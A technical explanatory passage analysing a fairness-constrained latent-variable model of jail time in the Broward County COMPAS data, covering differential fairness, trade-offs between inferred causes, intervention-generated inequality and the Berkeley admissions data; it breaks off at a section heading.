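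Jail time is the outcome the regression predicts, but it is also an input to both networks. The estimate of a person's risk therefore depends partly on how long they spent in jail, so a defendant who stayed longer only because they could not afford bail may look more dangerous.

### Differential fairness

The model's constraint uses a measure called differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues proposed in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) for decisions such as lending. "Intersectional" refers to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that racism and sexism interact, so that the harm they do to Black women together is greater than the sum of their separate harms. The measure therefore compares groups defined by both race and gender, such as non-white women and white men.

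For risk of crime, the definition requires that, for every level k and every pair of groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(z = k | group i) / P(z = k | group j) ≤ e^ε

The measure is the smallest ε that satisfies this. It equals the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' probabilities of being at the same level of risk. If every group has the same distribution of risk, ε is 0. If one group is three times as likely as another to be at some level, and no ratio is larger, ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. The 80% guideline from US employment law corresponds to an ε of 0.223.

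Foulds and colleagues illustrate the measure with a university whose admission rates for four groups, formed by race and gender, are 93%, 87%, 73% and 69%. The highest admission rate is only 1.35 times the lowest, but the rejection rates range from 7% to 31%, a ratio of about 4.5, so ε is 1.51. Rejection determines ε here because it is the rarer result. This will often happen, since small probabilities easily produce large ratios. In the jail-time model, ε may likewise depend mostly on a level of risk that few people have.

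In the same example, ε is 0.23 for gender alone and 0.87 for race alone. Foulds and colleagues prove that the value for a single characteristic cannot exceed the value for the combined groups. The admission rate for women, for instance, is an average of the rates for women of each race, so it cannot be higher than the highest of those rates or lower than the lowest. Limiting ε for the combined groups therefore also limits it for race and gender separately.

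Differential fairness also protects small groups as much as large ones. An alternative, subgroup fairness, multiplies each group's deviation from the overall average by the group's share of the population. Suppose one group has an 80% chance of a loan and the other has a 10% chance. If the second group makes up half the population, the subgroup fairness score is 0.175. If it makes up 5%, the score falls to 0.033, although its members are treated no better. The differential fairness score is ln 8, or 2.08, in both cases.

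Protecting small groups makes ε harder to estimate, because a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) lists this as a weakness of the measure.

Equal results are an appropriate goal only under certain moral and factual assumptions. Much of the research on risk assessment treats differences in risk between groups as legitimate. Foulds and colleagues argue that racism, poverty and mass incarceration produce many of those differences, and they favour equal results because they assume that people's potential differs little between groups. They acknowledge that ε cannot show whether discrimination or systemic factors caused a gap.

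### A penalty on inferred risk

Islam and colleagues train two versions of the model. The "vanilla" version maximises the ELBO. The constrained version minimises

−ELBO + λ × max(0, ε − ε₀)

where ε₀ is the target, usually zero, and λ determines how much fit the model gives up to reduce ε. They calculate ε only from the estimates of risk of crime. The objective contains no penalty for a gap in inferred disadvantage or in jail time, although users could choose to constrain disadvantage instead. The reason for constraining risk is the view that groups "are not inherently differently prone to criminal behavior", and that unfair social processes account for most of the differences in the data.

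Neither network takes race or gender as an input, unlike the law-school model of Kusner and colleagues, which used each student's race and sex to infer knowledge. Two people with the same juvenile record, prior crimes, COMPAS score and jail time therefore get the same risk estimate, whatever their race or gender. The penalty can make groups more alike only by changing how much the estimates depend on these inputs.

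This can waste a lot of information. In the invented example, 28% of group A and 40% of group B have a criminal record, and a record raises the estimated probability of high risk from 17% to 55%. If an analyst estimates risk from records alone and cannot use group membership, the two groups' averages will match only if everyone gets the same estimate. With several inputs, a network can rely more on those that differ little between groups, or combine inputs so that the differences cancel, but it will usually still lose some information about individuals.

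The model trains on batches of 128 or 256 people, and a batch may include few or no members of a small group. So Islam and colleagues keep running totals for each group and update them slightly with every batch. They also add a small constant to each count, so that ε stays finite even if a group has nobody at one level of risk.

### Training and choosing the models

The dataset covers about 6,910 people from Broward County. Islam and colleagues trained the models on data from 60% of them, used another 20% (the development set) to choose settings, and tested the results on the remaining 20%, roughly 1,380 people.

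At first the models tended to collapse to a poor solution, such as giving everyone the same level of risk. Collapse is common with discrete hidden variables, but it is especially awkward here because a model that gives everyone the same risk has an ε of zero and satisfies the fairness criterion perfectly. Several standard remedies failed. The researchers solved the problem with a "warm start", in which they first trained the model to predict jail time from risk of crime alone and then trained it on the full objective.

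The warm start may have influenced what the hidden causes came to represent. The first stage left out systemic disadvantage, so risk of crime could account for differences in jail time first, and disadvantage could then account for what remained. The paper does not compare this with the opposite order.

Islam and colleagues first chose the vanilla model with the highest log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data) on the development set. For the constrained version, they kept all the same settings, including the random seed, and varied only λ, trying 30 values from 0.1 to 100. Among the constrained models whose log-likelihood was no more than about 2% worse than the vanilla model's, they picked the one with the lowest ε.

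### Smaller gaps in inferred risk, and a worse fit

The penalty reduced every measure of disparity in inferred risk of crime, but by different amounts. In the table, the gaps are differences in probability (demographic parity) and the ratios come from the p%-rule. Each figure is for the risk level with the worst result.

| Disparity in risk of crime | Vanilla model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
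| ε | 1.744 | 1.304 |
| Subgroup fairness | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Race gap | 0.143 | 0.074 |
| Gender gap | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Race ratio | 40.8% | 41.1% |
| Gender ratio | 43.9% | 51.6% |

The race gap almost halved, but the race ratio barely changed. This could happen if the model assigned one risk level about half as often to everybody, which would narrow the gap without making the assignment proportionally more even. If both figures are for the same level, they imply that its probability fell from about 24% to 13% in one racial group and from 10% to 5% in the other.

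A large disparity also remained. An ε of 1.744 means that, for some level of risk, one group's probability was 5.7 times another's. In the constrained model the factor was 3.7, but the 80% guideline allows only 1.25. The method did much better in Islam and colleagues' other experiments, cutting ε from 0.739 to 0.221 in a model that sorted people in US census data into "hard-working" and not, and from 2.269 to 0.275 in one that sorted hospital patients into three clusters.

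The price in the jail-time model was a much worse fit:

| Fit to recorded jail time | Vanilla model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| R² (share of variance explained) | 0.274 | 0.112 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.578 | 0.662 |
| Mean squared error | 0.757 | 0.926 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.301 | −1.358 |

(The errors are not in days. Together with R² they imply that jail time had a variance of about 1, so the researchers must have rescaled it.)

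Islam and colleagues call this "a little sacrifice in predictive performances". That describes the log-likelihood fairly, since it fell by 4%, but the share of variance explained fell by more than half. Log-likelihood is on a logarithmic scale, so a rule that limits its percentage decline can allow a large loss of accuracy.

The risk estimates also became less informative about reoffending. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. Mutual information with rearrest within two years was 0.079 for the COMPAS score, 0.072 for the vanilla model's risk estimate and 0.048 for the constrained model's. Rearrest is a flawed measure of offending, so some of the lost information may have been about policing rather than crime, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

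### Small and mixed changes in inferred disadvantage

The result that gives the paper its wider interest concerns the hidden cause that the researchers did not constrain. Some measures of disparity in inferred systemic disadvantage worsened:

| Disparity in systemic disadvantage | Vanilla model | Constrained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.085 | 0.100 | Worse |
| Subgroup fairness | 0.005 | 0.006 | Worse |
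| Race gap | 0.027 | 0.015 | Better |
| Gender gap | 0.003 | 0.019 | Worse |
| Race ratio | 94.3% | 96.9% | Better |
| Gender ratio | 99.4% | 96.1% | Worse |

Islam and colleagues say the graph makes the result intuitive. Both hidden causes can alter jail time, they write, so "improving fairness for one of them can increase disparity in the other". They did not test this explanation separately, for example by penalising both hidden causes at once or using simulated data with known causes.

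The numbers support it only weakly. Both values of ε are well within the 80% guideline, and the increase from 0.085 to 0.100 raises the largest ratio between groups only from 1.09 to 1.11. The racial disparity shrank on both measures. If the race gap had shifted from risk to disadvantage in the model, the race gap in disadvantage should have grown.

Even in the vanilla model, inferred disadvantage hardly differed by race. The reported gaps and ratios imply that each racial group was split almost evenly between the two levels of disadvantage. The groups differed by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 14.3 points for risk of crime. Such a small difference is surprising for a variable meant to capture racism, among other things. The measures also omit the direction of the gap, so we can't tell from them whether the model inferred more disadvantage for white or non-white defendants.

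A small gap can widen even when there is only one hidden variable. In the census experiment, the penalty reduced the race gap from 0.059 to 0.011 and the gender gap from 0.100 to 0.020, but the gap between US nationals and others rose from 0.004 to 0.008. A penalty on ε targets the worst ratio between groups, and a gap that is already tiny can grow by more than it can shrink.

Chance could also explain the changes. Islam and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals and report a single trained model of each kind. As a rough check, suppose the test set contains 1,380 people, 19% of them women, as in one of ProPublica's samples, and each person is equally likely to count as having high or low disadvantage. The gender gap would then have a standard error of about 0.034, which is larger than the gap in either model. The actual uncertainty about the change is probably smaller, since the networks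 output probabilities and both models cover the same people, but an increase of 0.016 could still easily be noise.

The same research group had already studied this problem in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018). In one census dataset, the smallest group had 9,216 people when they divided the data by gender, 963 when they added nationality and 5 when they added race. Foulds, Islam and colleagues proposed estimating a distribution for ε instead of a single value. In the Broward County data, their preferred model estimated that ε was about 0.5 higher for COMPAS's labels than for actual rearrests, with a 50% probability that the difference was between 0.35 and 0.65. This uncertainty does not carry over directly to the jail-time model, which divides people into fewer racial groups, but the range of 0.3 is 20 times the change of 0.015 in the ε for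 disadvantage.

### Longer jail time for every group

Islam and colleagues also used both models to generate average jail time, in days, for the four groups formed by race and gender:

| Group | Vanilla model | Constrained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 17.68 | 17.87 | +0.19 |
| Non-white women | 7.45 | 13.08 | +5.63 |
| White women | 7.19 | 15.84 | +8.65 |
| White men | 8.38 | 12.60 | +4.22 |

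The widest gap in average jail time roughly halved, from 10.49 days (between non-white men and white women) to 5.27 days (between non-white men and white men). But no group's average fell. Non-white men, who had the longest stays in the vanilla model, still had the longest. The gap narrowed because the average rose for every other group, more than doubling for white women.

Some gaps between pairs of groups grew. In the vanilla model, white men spent 1.19 days longer in jail than white women. In the constrained model, white women spent 3.24 days longer than white men. White women also spent 0.26 days less than non-white women in the vanilla model, but 2.76 days more in the constrained model. Whether the constrained model is fairer depends on which groups one compares. Islam and colleagues describe its averages as similar across all groups, but they range from 12.6 to 17.9 days.

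The general increase is puzzling because both models were fitted to data on the same people, and an ordinary linear regression reproduces the average of the data used to fit it. Every group's average rose, so the overall average must have risen too, which means at least one of the models is wrong about how long people stayed in jail. The recorded averages for the four groups would show which model is closer, but the paper does not give them.

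These are also predictions, and nobody's time in jail changed. Judges might not follow a fairer score either. In *It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 critique of research based on such data, Bao, Zhou and colleagues note that many judges ignore risk-assessment tools' recommendations, and that some studies suggest judges depart from these recommendations more often for Black defendants. They consider the COMPAS data a poor basis for claims about real-world fairness. Islam and colleagues cited that critique in their preprint when they cautioned against over-interpreting their own results.

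The published version adds a warning that equalising jail time in this way "may have unintended consequences", because criminal justice reformers may not welcome longer stays for the less disadvantaged groups. The training objective rewards similar estimates of risk and a good fit to past jail time, but it does not favour shortening non-white men's stays over lengthening everyone else's.

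## When does changing one cause widen the gap in the outcome?

Reducing a cause of jail time can widen the gap in jail time between two groups, even if judges, police and defendants don't change their behavior. Whether it does depends on how much each cause contributes to the gap, in which direction, and how the causes combine. In practice, people often respond to a policy, which can change the result again.

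### When the causes add up

In the simplest case, risk of crime (Z) and systemic disadvantage (U) each add to jail time:

T = c + αZ + βU + e

Write z and u for each group's average risk and disadvantage. The difference in average jail time between group B and group A is then

gap = α(z_B − z_A) + β(u_B − u_A) = a + b

where a is the contribution of risk and b the contribution of disadvantage. If jail time has more than two causes, b can stand for all the others together.

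Suppose a programme gives both groups the same average risk. Now a is zero, and the gap is b. The gap has widened if b is further from zero than a + b was:

|b| > |a + b|

Squaring both sides and cancelling b² leaves

a(a + 2b) < 0

This is true only if a and b have opposite signs and a is smaller in size than 2b. Some examples, in months:

| Risk (a) | Disadvantage (b) | Gap before | Gap after equalising risk | Result |
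|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Narrows |
| −3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Widens |
| −8 | 5 | −3 | 5 | Widens and changes direction |
| −12 | 5 | −7 | 5 | Narrows and changes direction |

In the second row, group B has a lower risk of crime than group A but faces more disadvantage. Disadvantage adds five months to group B's average jail time relative to group A's, and lower risk takes off three, leaving a gap of two months. Equalising risk removes the three-month reduction, so the gap widens to five months.

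A wider gap does not necessarily mean that anyone is worse off. Suppose group A averages 8 months in jail and group B averages 10. A programme that lowers group A's risk to group B's level cuts group A's average to 5 months and leaves group B's at 10, so the gap grows from 2 months to 5. Raising group B's risk to group A's level would also produce a 5-month gap, but it would do so by adding 3 months to group B's average, so people would want only the first policy.

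A partial change can affect the gap differently from a complete one. In the second row, every step towards equal risk widens the gap. In the third row, the gap shrinks to zero as the contribution of risk goes from −8 to −5, then grows in the other direction. A programme that went three-quarters of the way to equal risk would leave a gap of three months, the same size as at the start, but with group B now serving longer.

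Two arrows pointing into the same outcome therefore do not imply a trade-off. If the group with more disadvantage also has the higher average risk, as in the first row, equalising either cause narrows the gap. Islam and colleagues pointed to the two arrows into jail time to explain why some measures of disparity in inferred disadvantage worsened. That explanation is not enough for real changes, because it leaves out whether the two causes push the gap in the same direction. Their graph also has no arrow from risk to disadvantage, so a real fall in someone's risk would not change that person's disadvantage.

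### When one cause multiplies another

The condition above assumes that disadvantage adds the same amount of jail time for everyone. Suppose instead that it multiplies the effect of risk:

T = Z(1 + U)

Here Z is a risk score, and U is 1 for heavily disadvantaged people and 0 for everyone else, so heavy disadvantage doubles jail time at any level of risk. Suppose the average risk score is 4 in group A and 5 in group B, and heavy disadvantage affects 20% of group A and 60% of group B, independently of risk within each group. Average jail time is then 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 months in group A and 5 × 1.6 = 8 months in group B, a gap of 3.2 months.

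Both causes now work against group B, so in an additive model equalising risk could only narrow the gap. With multiplication, the result depends on the level at which risk becomes equal:

| Average risk score in both groups | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

If a city closed the clinics and youth services that had kept risk down, and both groups ended up with a risk score of 10, their risk would be equal but the gap in the outcome would be wider than before. Any shared score above 8 would also widen the gap.

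Risk also no longer contributes a single amount to the gap. Raising group A's score from 4 to 5 adds 1.2 months at group A's level of disadvantage but 1.6 months at group B's. An analyst who reports that risk "explains" a certain share of the gap has to choose one of these values or use a decomposition method in which the choice is explicit.

When causes multiply, an equal benefit can also produce unequal gains. A universal programme widens a gap in this way when disadvantage weakens its benefit, as when a qualification raises pay less for people whom employers discriminate against. *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* lends support to Ceci and Papierno's claim that universal programmes will always help advantaged people more than disadvantaged ones, but "always" is too strong. In the jail-time example, disadvantage amplifies the harm that risk does, so lowering everyone's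 score by the same amount helps group B more.

### Unequal uptake

A programme can also widen a gap by reaching one group more than the other. In the earlier invented example, jail time averages 4.32 months in group A and 6.00 in group B, and 30% of each group has a high risk of crime. High risk adds 3.6 months on average, 2 directly and 1.6 by making a criminal record more likely.

Suppose a course moves everyone who finishes it, in either group, out of the high-risk category. Half of the high-risk people in group A finish, but only one in six in group B, where fewer people can take time off work to attend. The share of people at high risk falls to 15% in group A and 25% in group B. Average jail time falls to 3.78 months in group A and 5.82 in group B, but the gap grows from 1.68 months to 2.04 because the course has created a difference in risk between the groups that did not exist before.

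Public health researchers call this an intervention-generated inequality. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of individual, community and societal level interventions*, which deals with obesity in children, notes that it can arise from how well the programme works for each group, who has access to it, who takes it up and who sticks with it. The course above works equally well for each group, so the inequality comes only from differences in access, uptake or adherence. An evaluation that measured the course's effect only on people who completed it would find no difference between the groups and miss the inequality.

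The broadest recent evidence comes from *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026), which combined 35 systematic reviews published since 2017. It ranked interventions by how much effort they require from the people they are meant to help. Welfare payments, housing support and laws such as smoking bans require little effort, and they reduced inequalities most consistently. Education and behaviour-change programmes require more, and several kinds, including workplace schemes, school programmes and courses in managing one's own illness, worked less well for people of low socioeconomic status than for better-off people.

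Effort is not the only factor. Hayre and colleagues also found that help with quitting smoking narrowed disparities when it was tailored to disadvantaged groups, as did coordinated hospital discharge for homeless people. They rated only three of the 35 reviews as high quality and 16 as moderate. The evidence also concerns health, and uptake of a court-ordered course might differ from uptake of a voluntary one because people can't simply decline it.

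The policy with the biggest total benefit may not narrow the gap. *Equity impacts of interventions to increase physical activity among older adults* modelled such programmes in Germany and warns that the greatest gain for the population might come with a rise in health inequality. The course in the example lowers both groups' jail time, so a city that rejected it because of the gap would keep people in jail longer. It would be better to make the course easier for group B to attend.

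### Differences and ratios can disagree

Whether a gap has widened sometimes depends only on how we measure it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, points out that for a yes-or-no outcome, the difference between two groups' probabilities is zero exactly when their ratio is 1, and positive exactly when the ratio is above 1. The difference and the ratio therefore always agree on whether a gap exists and which group has the higher rate, but they can disagree on whether the gap has grown.

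The same is true of averages. An equal cut for everybody, like the one-month cut in the earlier example, leaves the difference between the averages unchanged but moves their ratio further from 1, because the same difference is larger relative to the smaller averages.

The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions. Suppose the course in the previous example cut high risk from 30% to 10% in group A and to 5% in group B. Average jail time would be 3.60 months in group A and 5.10 months in group B. The difference would shrink from 1.68 months to 1.50, while the ratio of group B's average to group A's would rise from 1.39 to 1.42. In general, the difference shrinks if the group with more jail time gets the larger cut in months, but the ratio shrinks only if that group gets the larger percentage cut. Here, group B's average falls by 0.90 months and group A's by 0.72, but these are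 cuts of 15% for group B and 17% for group A.

When the outcome is a probability, whether a ratio shows the gap widening can also depend on whether one counts the bad result or the good one. Suppose courts detain 10% of group A and 20% of group B before trial, and a reform reduces these rates to 1% and 3%. Group B was twice as likely as group A to be detained, and is now three times as likely. But its chance of release has risen from 89% of group A's to 98%. An opponent of the reform could accurately quote the first comparison, and a supporter the second. The rates themselves are more useful than either ratio for deciding whether to adopt the reform.

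### Acting further upstream

So far, disadvantage and risk have been separate causes. If hardship pushes some people into crime, the graph needs an arrow from disadvantage to risk. In a linear model, as Chiappa and Isaac show, one can find the effect along any pathway by multiplying the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect by adding up the pathways. If one unit of disadvantage raises risk by γ, the gap becomes

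gap = (β + αγ)(u_B − u_A)

provided that disadvantage is the only thing that differs between the groups. Equalising risk removes the αγ part and leaves the β part. Equalising disadvantage removes both.

If the probability of high risk in the invented example is 0.1 + 0.5U instead of 30% for everybody, it is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Disadvantage still adds 4.2 months to a person's jail time directly and through the criminal record, and now adds 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8 months through risk. The gap is 0.4 × 6 = 2.40 months.

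| Change | Gap in average jail time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 months |
| Equal risk in both groups | 1.68 months |
| Heavy disadvantage in group B cut from 60% to 40% | 1.20 months |
| Equal disadvantage in both groups | 0 |

Halving the difference in disadvantage narrows the gap in jail time more than eliminating the difference in risk does. It also cannot widen the gap in this model, whatever the signs of the pathways. If disadvantage lengthened jail time along one pathway and shortened it along another, halving the difference in disadvantage would halve both contributions, and so their sum.

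That guarantee no longer holds if the groups also differ in something else. Suppose group B is older, and this lowers its average jail time by 1.50 months. The gap is then 2.40 − 1.50 = 0.90 months. Equalising disadvantage would remove the 2.40 months, so group A would spend an average of 1.50 months longer in jail than group B. This gap is wider than the original and in the opposite direction. The earlier condition applies again, with all the effects of disadvantage counted as one contribution and the effect of age as the other.

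Public health researchers call structural measures such as better housing "upstream". The record of these measures in the review by Hayre and colleagues is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't confirm it, because upstream measures also tend to require little effort, and either feature could explain their success. *Do multiple community-based interventions on health promotion tackle health inequalities?* argues that the usual framework behind such advice doesn't specify causal pathways, so it can't be used to decide where to intervene.

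### The Berkeley admissions data

The 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are a real case in which two pathways seem to have opposite signs. (The story often includes a lawsuit against the university, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) traces this to writers copying one another, and found no such case.) These are the figures for the six largest departments, which the published data identify only by letter:

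| Department | Men admitted, out of those who applied | Women admitted, out of those who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

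One pathway, from gender through the choice of department to admission, works against women because half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A and B, the departments that were easiest to get into. The other, from gender to the decision within each department, favours women on balance. In the textbook treatment *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) calculated that if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted.

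Removing the first pathway would therefore turn a gap of 14 points in men's favour into one of about four points in women's favour. Removing the second would widen the original gap. How much it would widen depends on whose admission rates everyone gets:

| Rule within each department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 44.5% | 30.4% | 14.2 points |
| Women admitted at the men's rate | 44.5% | 30.2% | 14.3 points |
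| Everyone admitted at the department's overall rate | 45.1% | 29.5% | 15.6 points |
| Men admitted at the women's rate | 51.6% | 30.4% | 21.3 points |

The range is wide because the two pathways interact. Women's largest advantage was in department A, where their admission rate was 20 points higher than men's. Removing that advantage affects only 108 women, whereas extending it to men affects 825 men. Extending it would also require many more places. The third change is the most realistic of the three because it keeps the number of places in each department the same.

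The pattern extends beyond these six departments. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined all 12,763 applications to the university's 101 graduate departments and programmes. Women's admission rate across the university was 9.7 percentage points lower than men's. But 60 more women got in than would have if each department had admitted both sexes at its overall rate. Giving those 60 places to men would have widened the gap to 11.8 points. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with a similar thought experiment, in which departments ignore gender and the applications stay the same.

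The advantage within departments was small, though, and may not have lasted. Bickel and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.003 that an imbalance as large as 60 would arise by chance. In the previous four years, the imbalance ranged from four fewer women than expected to 25 more, and chance could easily explain each of these figures. The evidence for the department pathway is much stronger. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, and departments with more female applicants tended to be harder to get into.

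Bickel and colleagues traced part of this pathway back to school mathematics. Departments that required more mathematics admitted a larger share of their applicants, and women had less preparation in the subject. The paper suggested that universities use their influence to equalise what girls and boys learn at school. That would be an upstream intervention, but its effect on the gap is harder to calculate than it looks from the table above. An engineering department with a fixed number of places would have to reject more people if more women applied.

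Departments can also have opposite biases that cancel, leaving a zero balance within departments. Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", as an example. Machismatics has 400 male and 200 female applicants and admits 250 men and 50 women. Social warfare has 150 male and 450 female applicants and admits no men and 200 women. Each department is heavily biased, but the university admits 45% of men and 38% of women, the same rates as if machismatics admitted half of each sex and social warfare admitted a third of each. If the university reformed only social warfare, it would admit 55% of men and 31% of women overall, and the gap would grow from 7 points to 24. Reforming both departments would bring the gap back to 7. A partial reform can thus look like a failure in the overall figures even though it removed a real injustice.

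All these calculations treat a difference in admission rates within a department as an effect of gender on the decision. Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women were equally qualified within each discipline. This assumption cannot be tested with their data because, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes, the data contain no measure of applicants' qualifications. If the 108 women who applied to department A were unusually strong candidates, a committee that ignored gender might still have admitted 82% of them. Gender would then have no direct effect on that department's decisions, and telling the committee to ignore it would not change the gap.

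The statistician William Kruskal raised a related objection in the 1970s: a hidden cause, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Department is then a collider, and comparing men and women within it can mislead. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, worked out what the data can still establish if such a cause exists. For each department d, consider how much more likely a woman would be than a man to get in if everyone applied there. That direct effect must lie between

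P(applied to d and admitted | woman) + P(applied to d and rejected | man) − 1

and

1 − P(applied to d and rejected | woman) − P(applied to d and admitted | man)

For department A, the limits are −84 and +80 percentage points. They are so far apart because 94% of the women and 69% of the men applied elsewhere, and nobody knows how department A would have judged them. Bhadane and colleagues found that models with and without a direct effect of gender could have produced the data for all six departments, and concluded that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from these data. The table of alternative rules is still correct as arithmetic about admission rates, but nobody recorded the facts about the applicants needed to tell whether equal rates would have meant equal treatment.

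## Why can equalising one inferred cause shift disparity to another?

A real programme changes people's circumstances, which may change their time in jail, but a constraint on inference changes neither. If the constraint makes a model attribute less of a recorded gap in jail time to risk of crime, the model has to attribute more of it to something else or leave more unexplained.

### Accounting for a four-day gap

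In an invented example, recorded jail time averages 20 days in group A and 24 days in group B. A model starts everyone at 15 days, then adds 10 for a high risk of crime and 5 for heavy disadvantage. The inferred share of high-risk people is 30% in group A and 60% in group B, and the inferred share of heavily disadvantaged people is 40% in group A and 60% in group B. The 30-point difference in risk therefore accounts for 10 × 0.3 = 3 days of the gap, and the 20-point difference in disadvantage accounts for 5 × 0.2 = 1 day.

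Now an analyst requires the inferred risk to be equal, and the model settles on 45% for both groups. Risk no longer accounts for any of the gap, but the recorded gap is still four days. The model can respond in three ways, or with a mixture of them:

| Response | Days due to risk | Days due to disadvantage | Days unexplained | Gap in inferred disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no constraint) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 20 points |
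| Infer heavy disadvantage for 10% of A and 90% of B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 80 points |
| Raise the effect of disadvantage from 5 days to 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 points |
| Fit the data worse | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 points |

In the last row, the model predicts 21.5 days for group A and 22.5 for group B, so each prediction is off by 1.5 days. Changing the 15-day baseline would not help, because both groups share it.

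Training favours the mixture that best fits the data overall. Inferring heavy disadvantage for 90% of group B may conflict with those people's recorded ages and charges. A 20-day effect of disadvantage implies large differences in jail time between members of the same group, which may not exist. If both of these worsen the fit too much, the model will leave part of the gap unexplained.

Raising the effect of disadvantage quadruples its contribution to the gap without changing anyone's inferred disadvantage, so a measure that compares only the inferred shares would not detect this shift.

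### Explaining away

The two estimates are also linked for each person, because jail time is a collider, like the criminal record in the earlier example. Once we know how long someone spent in jail, evidence for one cause usually makes the other less likely. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of machine-learning methods, calls this explaining away.

Take a defendant who spent 25 days in jail. Suppose that, before we look at the jail time, each hidden cause is as likely to be present as absent, and that all other influences on jail time have a standard deviation of 5 days. The probability of heavy disadvantage is then 38% if the defendant's risk is high and 82% if it is low.

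In an additive model with normally distributed errors, the strength of this link has a simple formula. Divide the odds of heavy disadvantage for a high-risk person by the odds for a low-risk person. If the causes are independent, this ratio is 1 before anyone looks at jail time. Afterwards it is

exp(−β_z β_u / σ²)

where β_z and β_u are the effects of risk and disadvantage, and σ² is the variance of the other influences. Here it is e⁻², or about 0.14, however long the defendant spent in jail. The link weakens as the other influences grow. In this example the two hidden causes explain 56% of the variance in jail time, but in the unconstrained model of Islam and colleagues the hidden causes and the charge together explain only 27%, so explaining away is probably weaker there.

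The link can also reverse, so that evidence for one cause makes the other more likely. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives a condition under which this happens. Its example is a fire that needs both flammable material and an ignition source. If there is smoke, finding one is a reason to suspect the other. Jail time would work the same way if judges added 15 days only for defendants who were both high-risk and disadvantaged. For the defendant with 25 days, the probability of heavy disadvantage would then be 82% if risk were high and 50% if it were low, so a lower estimate of risk would also lower the estimate of disadvantage. Islam and colleagues' explanation, that both causes can alter jail time, is therefore incomplete for inferred causes as well as real ones, because the result also depends on how the causes combine.

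### Estimating the two causes separately

An exact calculation would give a probability to every combination of risk and disadvantage. Islam and colleagues instead estimate each cause with its own network and treat the two estimates as independent given the data. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) call this simplification the mean-field approach in *Variational Inference*, and note that variational inference generally understates uncertainty.

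For the defendant with 25 days, the exact probability is 26% that both causes are present and 6% that neither is. The best pair of separate estimates is 73% for high risk and 51% for heavy disadvantage. Multiplying these out gives 37% for both and 13% for neither. Both figures are too high because separate estimates cannot represent that probably only one of the causes is present.

Separate estimates can still compensate for each other, because training fits them to the same jail time. If r is the estimated probability of high risk, the best estimate of the log-odds of heavy disadvantage is

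β_u (t − β₀ − β_z r − β_u/2) / σ²

where t is jail time and β₀ the baseline. A larger r makes this smaller. If a fairness penalty pushes r from 73% down to 50%, the best estimate of heavy disadvantage rises from 51% to 62%.

The jail-time model also limits this compensation because its disadvantage network takes age, charge degree and jail time as inputs, but not the criminal record. Suppose two defendants with the same age and charge degree each spent 25 days in jail. Before we consider jail time, high risk is 80% likely for the first, who has a long record, and 20% likely for the second, who has a clean one. The exact probability of heavy disadvantage is then 42% for the first and 66% for the second, but the network has to give them the same estimate. Any shift from risk to disadvantage can therefore happen only on average, across everyone with the same age, charge degree and jail time.

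Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, compared joint and separate estimation of hidden causes on simulated data in which two hidden causes affect one partly recorded variable. Joint estimation gave many plausible combinations, in which a higher value of one cause went with a lower value of the other. Separate estimation gave almost a single point. Joint estimation also reconstructed the recorded variable more accurately, although Perlino and colleagues say it remains an open question when it improves predictions in general. *Structured Stochastic Variational Inference* (2014) studied a different link, between a model's hidden variables and its parameters, and found that restoring it reduced bias and made training less likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

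The model could also satisfy the constraint if the risk network learned to give similar estimates for every group while the model's equations still implied different levels of risk. Islam and colleagues calculate their penalty from the network's output, and *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (2017) points out that a constraint on approximate estimates need not hold for the probabilities that the model implies. This mismatch would lower the ELBO, but a strong enough penalty could outweigh that reduction. Each person has only six possible combinations of hidden causes, so researchers could check for the mismatch by calculating the exact probabilities.

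### Do the jail-time results fit this account?

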